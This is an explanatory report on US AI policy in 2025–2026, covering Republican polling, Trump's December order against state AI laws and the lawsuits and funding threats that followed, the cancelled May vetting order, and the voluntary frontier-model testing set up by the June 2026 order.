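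However, when the AI Policy Institute interviewed voters just after Trump signed the June order, which kept testing voluntary, 72 percent of Republicans still backed mandatory tests. Among voters of all parties, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording. A smaller majority of Republicans, 61 percent, preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Only 20 percent of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

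### How much voters care, and what they would give up

In the most useful poll on trade-offs, Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. They were divided when the pollsters asked them to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, and building AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who did not identify with MAGA, 54 percent chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing each option.

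Those MAGA voters are the people Bannon and Kremer can most plausibly claim to represent. Their split suggests that the letter does not express a settled view among them, but Sacks's argument about China had not won them over either. In 2025, Gallup asked about keeping safety rules if that meant slower development, without making China part of the trade-off, and 79 percent of Republicans chose to keep the rules. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were not "buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome" but did not want to "shut the whole thing down" either.

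Many people have also thought little about the details. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent of adults would let the federal government block a risky system. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The poll gives no separate figures for Republicans. Even sincere opinions like these can change once a campaign starts or a popular product arrives late.

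The polls also don't show how many Republicans would vote against a candidate, or spend a Saturday protesting, over the approval of AI models. Humans First had more success with data centres, which affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods. In July, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in heavy rain and wildfire smoke at a New Jersey protest that Humans First co-hosted. They clearly cared, but they had come to stop a data centre from being built. They included Republicans, Democrats and people from neither party, and those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

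The reported questions also leave out who would run an approval system. Republicans who would trust Trump's officials to hold back a dangerous model might not trust a Democratic president's officials to do the same.

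## Why did the order against state AI laws divide the right?

Steve Bannon and other populists had already fallen out with the White House over state AI laws five months before the Humans First letter. In a December 2025 order, Trump told several federal agencies to act against state AI laws that he considered excessive. Few Republicans objected to a single national standard, but Congress had not passed one. The order's conservative critics thought Trump was trying to remove existing rules for AI companies before there were new ones to replace them.

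### How the light-touch policy began

President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and share safety test results with the government, but it did not require them to get approval. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, telling officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that got in the way of American dominance in AI. As Arroyo (2025) explains in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, Trump framed the December order as an extension of Executive Order 14179. The Humans First signatories were therefore asking him for a stricter rule than the one he had revoked.

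In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which mostly recommended removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. The plan also recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws. It called for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so voluntary testing was part of the light-touch policy almost from the start.

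### Two defeats in Congress

The surest way to displace state AI laws is an act of Congress, and the administration's allies tried that first. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill. Senators turned it into a condition on federal broadband money. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, some lawyers think a plain ban would be unconstitutional because Congress may not commandeer state governments, but Congress has wide freedom to attach conditions to the money it gives them.

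On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Fewer senators opposed preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Still, EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, counted 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators from both parties among the moratorium's opponents. But Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, publicly backed it.

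The White House then tried to get preemption into the annual defence bill. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports that Congress left it out despite intense pressure from Trump and the technology industry. Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, blamed the failure on divisions among Republicans. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told him that states wanted to act because Congress was slow. Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the Senate's leading critics of the technology companies, said, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though."

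Objections from Congress, including from Republicans, delayed the order after a draft leaked in November. In the final version, Trump asked his advisers to write a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. As a concession, he told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful ones on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. The leaked draft had no such exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster.

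### The argument among conservatives

In the order's first section, Trump argued that 50 different regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He also described a race with adversaries and said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

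The complaint about 50 regimes is partly valid. A developer can't easily train a different frontier model for each state, so it may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. Trump had made this point, warning that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". A voter in Texas has no say over what California's legislators decide. But Trump exaggerated when he said at the signing that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states". Colorado's law, the only state law he singled out in the order, required disclosures, reports and steps to prevent discrimination, but not approval before release.

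The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow American developers, and Trump gave no estimate. He credited his policies with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment, which suggests that the state laws passed by then had not deterred investors much. He could reply that some of the most demanding laws, including Colorado's, had yet to take effect.

Bannon objected to freeing companies from state law without putting them under federal law, which he called "amnesty." He told Axios that David Sacks had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation" and was now misleading the president about preemption.

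Two Republican governors wanted states to keep the power to write some of the rules for AI companies. Ron DeSantis of Florida wrote on X in November 2025 that taking jurisdiction over AI away from the states would be a subsidy to Big Tech, and would stop states from protecting children and dealing with data centres' demands on power and water. In December he added that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, although Congress in theory could. Spencer Cox of Utah called for a different order, centred on human flourishing, and said that states had to help protect children and families.

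The populists also pitched two alternative drafts of the order to the White House in the week of the signing, but it accepted neither. Axios reported the attempt without describing the drafts' contents, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides were by then.

Republicans in Congress mostly kept quiet after Trump signed the order. The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* reported that none of those wary of AI had condemned it by the following afternoon. Hawley had said nothing, nor had Senator Ron Johnson or Representatives Chip Roy, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene, all of whom had spoken against a moratorium. Blackburn was the only one to comment, and she supported Trump's call for federal standards. The silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because less than a day had passed, but it suggests that they found it easier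 to oppose a clause in a bill than an order the president had signed.

Sacks tried to reassure the doubters. He described the order as a statement of principles and "a set of tools", not an amnesty or a moratorium, and said the administration would not challenge every state AI law.

### What the order could do to a state law

DeSantis was right that a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Another firm, Baker Botts, advised companies to keep complying with the AI laws already in force in California and Texas. Republican legislatures, including Texas's, were passing such laws too.

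Trump therefore had to work indirectly. He told federal lawyers to sue states, threatened to withhold money, and asked two independent agencies to interpret laws they already administered as overriding state AI laws. He also asked Congress for a statute, the only one of these steps that could settle the matter quickly.

### The lawsuits

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General did so by memorandum on 9 January 2026, according to LexBlog, a legal publishing site. The Justice Department formed a separate AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate enforcement against people who misuse AI, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Trump suggested two main arguments to the Litigation Task Force: that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate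 commerce, and that existing federal regulations preempt them. He also let it use any other ground, which it needed to do in its first case.

That case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered software for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

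The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection instead of interstate commerce. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that its claim had two halves. Suppose that lending software turns down more applicants of one race, although nobody designed it to. Colorado expected the developer to take steps to prevent that, and the department argued that this amounted to forcing companies to discriminate. The law also exempted software meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department called permission to discriminate. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said that it would not let states force "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

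Three days later a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law, and on 14 May Polis signed a narrower replacement, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* recounts. The new law focuses on telling consumers when an automated tool has materially influenced an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC thought the change might leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over.

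Colorado's change to its law was the order's clearest success, though the task force was only partly responsible. The legislature had already postponed the old law once, and the governor wanted less state regulation. Because Colorado changed the law so soon, the case also did little to test whether the department's arguments would persuade a court. A state determined to defend its law might do better.

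Minnesota was one such state. Its legislature had voted almost unanimously to ban AI tools that "nudify" people by turning photographs of them into fake nudes. xAI sued again, a judge refused to block the law, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement that month supporting the company and citing the December order. The department's lawyers argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was so broad that the ban would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. That may be a fair criticism of the drafting. They also warned that states must not hinder "national and economic security", a concern that is harder to connect with a ban on these tools.

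The filing would have confirmed the fears of conservatives who had worried about children. ZwillGen had told its clients that Trump explicitly exempted child safety from federal preemption efforts, but the order's exemption applies only to the bill that his advisers were to write. It doesn't stop the Justice Department from opposing a state law in court. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, but the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied by pointing to how people had used xAI's chatbot Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

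### The broadband money

Trump's financial threat involved the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The administration had changed the programme's rules to favour cheaper connections. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, put the savings at $21 billion in *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026). States hoped to spend their shares on other things, known as non-deployment uses. Under the order, a state with an "onerous" AI law would lose access to that money as far as federal law allowed.

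Trump also told every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still get a grant if it agreed not to enforce the law while it received the money.

Such conditions can be lawful, but the Supreme Court has set limits, which Morrison Foerster illustrates with two cases. In 1987 the court let Congress withhold five percent of a state's highway money unless the state raised its drinking age to 21, because the condition was closely related to road safety and the sum was modest. In 2012 it refused to let the federal government threaten all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and called the threat a "gun to the head". A state could argue that regulating hiring software has little to do with laying fibre-optic cable. The administration also has a problem because Trump,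 rather than Congress, added this condition, and an agency has to distribute money on the terms Congress set.

No court had to decide, because NTIA did not issue the rules. It was due to publish them by 11 March 2026 but postponed them a few days before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September the agency announced that some of the $21 billion would instead go to a new round of connections for homes and businesses that still lacked service. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that this would cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. NTIA said it would deal with other uses once it had a better idea of the cost. The schedule in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) allows up to 277 days for the whole process, which would run into June 2027.

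By then the delay was annoying Republicans because their states wanted to spend the money, a reason unrelated to AI. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, pressed the administration for the guidance on 30 September.

### The list and the two agencies

The funding threat was supposed to rest on a list of onerous state AI laws, which the Commerce Department had 90 days to compile. The list was to include any laws that made models "alter their truthful outputs" or forced companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The task force would use it to choose which laws to challenge, and NTIA to choose which states to penalise, though listing a law would not invalidate it. The list was also due on 11 March but had still not appeared by 24 April, according to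 Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

The missing list also delayed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication. The standard would preempt conflicting state rules. As of April, the 90-day period had not begun. The FCC's chairman had earlier suggested using a law that stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services. Applying that law to AI models would be a stretch, because customers reach the models over a network but the models do not provide one.

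The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got further, publishing a proposed policy statement in July 2026, about four months late. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC would consider a company deceptive if it distorted an AI system's outputs towards undisclosed aims when users expect something else. The commission reasoned that a state law requiring such distortion conflicts with the federal ban on deception. It says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

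The argument has a gap, because if the deception lies in hiding the adjustment, a company could obey both laws by disclosing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the commission that it had no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress had left alone, and that the proposal would let federal officials judge which AI outputs were accurate enough (EFF, 2026). Conservatives had accused Humans First of wanting much the same power over AI outputs. The news service Stateline also pointed out that Colorado had repealed the provision the FTC used as its example.

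Informal pressure, which doesn't have to survive a challenge in court, may have mattered as much as any of these steps. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked.

### The bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its four-page legislative recommendation in March 2026. Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

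The first detailed attempt to build on it was bipartisan. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) put at 269 pages. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and the leading ones would face an audit twice a year. The draft already differed greatly from the 2025 moratorium, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

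Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a "duty of care"). It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, a year after Trump signed his order.

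### Preemption and approval are separate questions

The dispute over the December order was about which level of government may regulate AI. The May letter raised a separate question, whether a developer needs the government's permission to release a model. Bannon and Sacks were on opposite sides of both disputes, with Bannon opposing the order and signing the letter.

Heron, the hypothetical model that can be tricked into breaking into water utilities, shows how the answers can be combined. If Congress bars states from regulating AI development and does nothing else, Heron's developer no longer has to publish the safety plan that California requires of large developers, and it can sell Heron on 1 June. If Congress also requires federal approval, as the signatories asked, the developer is still exempt from California's requirement but can't sell Heron until the federal government approves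 it.

Someone could want that second law without contradiction. The utilities at risk may be in any state, and few states could match the federal government's classified knowledge of cyberattacks. A single federal examination would also answer Trump's complaint about 50 approvals and give him the one national standard he wants, though not a "minimally burdensome" one. A conservative who distrusts federal licensing and thinks each state should decide for itself could just as consistently oppose both preemption and approval.

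The letter's published passages concern federal approval, not preemption of state laws. But several of the signatories' employers asked the Senate in September to let states go further than any federal standard, because state laws are a fallback if the federal rule turns out to be weak, and giving them up is the main thing that supporters of regulation can offer the industry in a negotiation. If Congress traded state laws for federal testing, it could suspend those laws on the day the bill passed, while the testing office would need months or years to hire staff and design its tests, and a later administration could neglect it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by delaying preemption until federal testing was working.

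Bannon's charge of "amnesty" fits the 2025 moratoriums well, because they would have displaced state laws without adding any federal safety rules. It fits the September draft much less well, because the draft would have let the federal government stop a release, which no state could then do.

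## Why did the White House plan a vetting order and then cancel the signing?

Alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, White House officials began planning an order on AI vetting weeks before Humans First sent its letter. Trump canceled the signing on 21 May 2026 after David Sacks phoned him to object. Trump had not been keen on the order himself, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Most public information about the episode comes from anonymous officials and industry sources, and Elon Musk and Meta dispute parts of their account.

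### Mythos and the first plans

The administration had once dismissed this kind of worry. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts his speech with the mood in Washington a year later.

Officials knew about Mythos by February 2026. By the time Anthropic announced it in April, they feared what it could do to critical infrastructure and national security, according to an official who spoke to Politico (cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that some officials also worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterms.

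Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos gave the government little extra time. OpenAI soon had GPT-5.5, which Kahn described as almost as capable, and let a wider circle of partners use it. The officials who had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos did not scrutinise OpenAI's programme as closely. A common procedure would at least have treated the two companies alike.

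Mythos was also awkward for the administration because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The working group that the New York Times described on 4 May would have brought technology executives and officials together to design oversight of new models. One option was a formal government review. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models without the power to block their release. White House staff had described some of these plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). A White House official would neither confirm nor deny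 the story, and told Reuters that talk of potential orders was "speculation".

The next day CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before public release and study them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. If testers had such a version of Heron, the hypothetical model that can break into water utilities, they could discover that ability without first finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards. CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and a spokesperson said they were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

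On 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump to commend his administration's "reported intent to screen frontier AI models". Humans First sent its own letter four days later. Officials were therefore already discussing vetting when the Humans First signatories asked for a stricter version of it.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

By early May the White House had worked on several draft orders without agreeing on how strict the vetting should be. Mitchell reported that some officials wanted to make government contracts conditional on companies submitting their models for review before release. A company that refused would have lost a large customer. Vetting could also help people who mainly wanted to override state AI laws. An industry source told Mitchell that Democrats had become more interested in negotiating over the administration's legislative framework since the news of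 possible vetting orders.

Kevin Hassett made the disagreement public on 6 May when he compared AI models to drugs. He told Fox that the White House was studying an order that would give everybody "a clear road map".

Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, responded on X that evening from an account that Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) described as new. She wrote that the administration would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". The passages that reporters quoted didn't name Hassett or the FDA, but the reporters took her post as a correction, and Axios listed her and Sacks among those who quickly played down Hassett's remarks.

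Wiles had not rejected testing. She wrote that the administration wanted to deploy "the best and safest tech" quickly, and an official later told Politico she was "very much concerned" about the risks and more hawkish than her middle position suggested. A voluntary scheme suited both aims, because officials could examine a dangerous model early without having to approve every release. Hassett soon backed down, and the draft order that followed made vetting voluntary.

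### The contest for control

Officials also fought over which agency would do the testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that the administration was "sharply split" over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role. Defense One (2026) reported that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already testing Mythos.

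The intelligence agencies had a strong case for doing the cyber testing. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and can compare a model's abilities with classified techniques. Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to secret information or the same skill in advanced cyber methods. But CAISI had more experience testing AI models, and its new agreements allowed for work in classified settings.

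Secrecy was the main drawback of relying on intelligence agencies. Görgen (2026) argued in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the FDA is a civilian regulator whose decisions people can read and challenge in court, whereas intelligence agencies classify their work by default. His criticism is strongest on accountability, because a developer or a court might need to know why officials thought Heron dangerous, even though nobody should publish instructions for getting Heron into a water utility.

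During the contest, CAISI took down the web page announcing its new agreements within days of the announcement. Lawfare, citing the Washington Post, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. A source told Axios that staff were given no explanation for the instruction, and neither the White House nor Commerce would comment on the record. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played only a minimal role in work on the order.

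The Treasury's role was harder to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos, and his concern for the banks gave him a reason to be involved. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, normally lead on serious software flaws. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had.

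The argument continued after the May draft. In June, Axios reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

### What Trump was due to sign

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the full text of the May draft, most of which concerned the government's own defences. Agencies would have had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury would have formed a "clearinghouse" with willing companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which were real and help distribute the repairs, starting with the most urgent.

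The draft's section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to develop classified cyber tests to identify "covered frontier models", an arrangement that Trump kept in the June order. In the same 60 days, agencies would design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model early. NIST's director had only a consulting role, and the draft did not mention CAISI.

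The access period was up to 90 days, counted back, as in the June order, from the model's release to other trusted partners rather than the public. For Heron, it could have started on 31 January, before the developer had finished training the model. The developer could also have offered officials only a week with the finished model, or no access at all.

Axios reported that one industry source asked whether a company could still share a model during those 90 days with allied countries that wanted to test it themselves. The draft did not define "trusted partners," so a foreign testing institute might have counted as one.

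The drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorised mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. That came close to directly refusing what the Humans First signatories wanted, although Gizmodo wrote that they had urged Trump to sign the order. The only new pressure on anyone outside government was an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

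### 20 and 21 May

Sacks had known about the order for days. Officials including Cairncross, science adviser Michael Kratsios and White House Staff Secretary Will Scharf briefed him that week. He told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter access period, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post account based largely on anonymous sources. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon.

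That night Sacks began raising objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a senior White House official said in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

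Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. His call is the best-supported part of the story, because several news organisations cited people inside the government who described his intervention. But some of those people had worked on the order and had a reason to blame Sacks rather than the president.

The evidence about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. Axios reported that both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post also reported that their calls had helped persuade him, but one of its sources put the calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing. In that version, he told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward. Musk called the Post's report false and wrote that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". He added that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said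 that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

These accounts conflict on the timing. If the Post's source is right about the afternoon, Musk and Zuckerberg could have reinforced Trump's decision without causing it, which would also be consistent with their denials. Musk's claim not to know the order's contents is plausible, but his company, xAI, had signed its government testing agreement with CAISI about two weeks earlier.

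Trump told reporters he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects ..." and thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. He also talked about the jobs AI was bringing. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* quotes him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He didn't say which aspects he disliked. The draft's terms were voluntary, so "blocker" is a strange description unless he shared Sacks's fear of what the scheme might become.

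Anonymous sources gave other explanations. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not attend at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people. Poor attendance might explain postponing the ceremony, but not Trump's complaint about the order itself.

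### Sacks's case against the order

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and help China. The first point was largely true, given CAISI's agreements. The second depended on how long testing would take. Cai and colleagues reported that industry representatives had asked the White House to cut the review period from 90 days to 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the order, accepted that a company taking part would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff for times when companies release many models, citing an estimate that six had recently come out in three months.

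Other officials cited China as a reason for review. They said that without review, China could manipulate the new American models to attack the United States. Both sides could be right about the danger and still disagree about how best to guard against it. A delay of a few weeks does the most harm when a Chinese rival is close behind, but early access to Heron is also most useful then, because the utilities have less time to make repairs.

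Sacks also warned that the order could hold up small updates, which developers release often. The officials who wrote it replied that minor updates would not be delayed, according to *Silicon override*. Their draft did not explicitly exempt updates, so companies would have had to rely on the scheme being voluntary and on how the agencies designed it.

His most serious objection was that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. One senior official unintentionally gave him some support by telling Politico of the plan, "It wasn't mandatory, but we did get an agreement from all of them". If every major developer has promised to take part, a company that later refuses will attract attention. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that officials choosing the trusted partners could also favour some businesses over others.

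But cancelling the order left officials with the informal power they had reportedly used over Mythos. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called this approach "opaque and essentially lawless". A published procedure would have given companies something to cite when officials asked for more than it required. Sacks's objection was therefore a better argument for tightening the draft than for keeping the existing arrangement.

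He also warned that a future administration could abuse the review system. White House officials answered that the order would not bind future presidents anyway. That is correct, and a later president could impose stricter rules even if Trump signed nothing. But doing so would be easier with a classified test and trained staff already in place.

### The executives' access to Trump

Before the 2024 election, Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his own San Francisco home, Fortune (2025) reported. Trump appeared on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and announced his AI Action Plan at a Washington event that the podcast co-hosted in July 2025. Sacks's venture capital firm has invested in technology companies, including the weapons maker Anduril.

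Musk had led Trump's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. Zuckerberg had criticised Trump during his first term but became a vocal supporter, and Kahn's article included a photograph of him talking to Sacks at a White House dinner. The Post described Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies as important political donors whom the Republican Party might depend on in future. None of the accounts of 21 May offers evidence that Trump cancelled the signing in return for money, but these ties help explain why Sacks could reopen a settled question with one phone call.

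Companies that favoured the order also had access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared beside Trump at a White House news conference on the second day of his term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Wiles some weeks before the cancelled signing. Görgen reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Sacks spoke to Trump last, after the order's supporters in industry had helped shape the draft through official meetings.

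OpenAI's support was fairly public. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters the week before the planned signing that the company believed in working with the government on AI safety. Semafor, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI supported the order. Anthropic reportedly favoured it too. Both companies were already working with government testers, so the voluntary scheme would probably have required less change from them than from some competitors. Sources at leading developers had told Axios in early May that cooperation could help them avoid harsher measures and get defensive tools to security teams sooner. Politico did not name the companies that wanted a 14-day limit, and a developer could have supported the order while asking for a shorter limit.

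The administration was as divided as the industry. Semafor's sources said the order's opponents had won over officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. Hassett runs the council, so some of his officials were apparently helping to stop a plan much milder than the one he had described on television. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly thought the order did not go far enough.

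### No public reply to the letter

The White House does not appear to have answered the Humans First letter publicly, though it may have replied privately. Axios, the Washington Examiner and WCBM included no response in their reports, and The Daily Beast said it had asked for one. Trump did not mention the letter in his reported remarks about the cancelled signing three days after its publication. After the cancellation, a White House spokesperson said only that the president's team was "united" in balancing the competing aims of AI policy.

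Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then worked to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some people involved pushed for mandatory testing, as the signatories had asked, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme and a 30-day access period in the version Trump signed on 2 June.

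## What did the June order grant, and how has it worked?

The June order set up a form of the government testing that the Humans First signatories wanted, but companies could refuse it and no official had to approve a model. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, 12 days after calling off the signing of the May draft. Before the end of the month, his administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. It did both before agencies had finished designing the review Trump had ordered.

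### How the review is meant to work

Much of the order is about defending computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer written for Congress, says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design a set of classified tests and a voluntary review.

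The NSA's director decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the threshold, and it protects any real attack techniques that the testers use. But it also prevents developers from working out in advance whether their models will be covered. Under the text published by the White House, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

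As in the May draft, the developer starts the process by asking whether its model is covered, and officials can't demand a model that hasn't been offered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, and the two sides choose together which "trusted partners" get the model next. Trump also told officials in the order to help organisations such as local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that can be tricked into breaking into water utilities, might therefore agree with officials to give it to some utilities first, so they can find and fix their own weaknesses.

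Section 3 sets no standard that a model must pass, and officials do not decide at any stage whether a model may go on sale. Trump also kept the May draft's language disclaiming any mandatory licensing.

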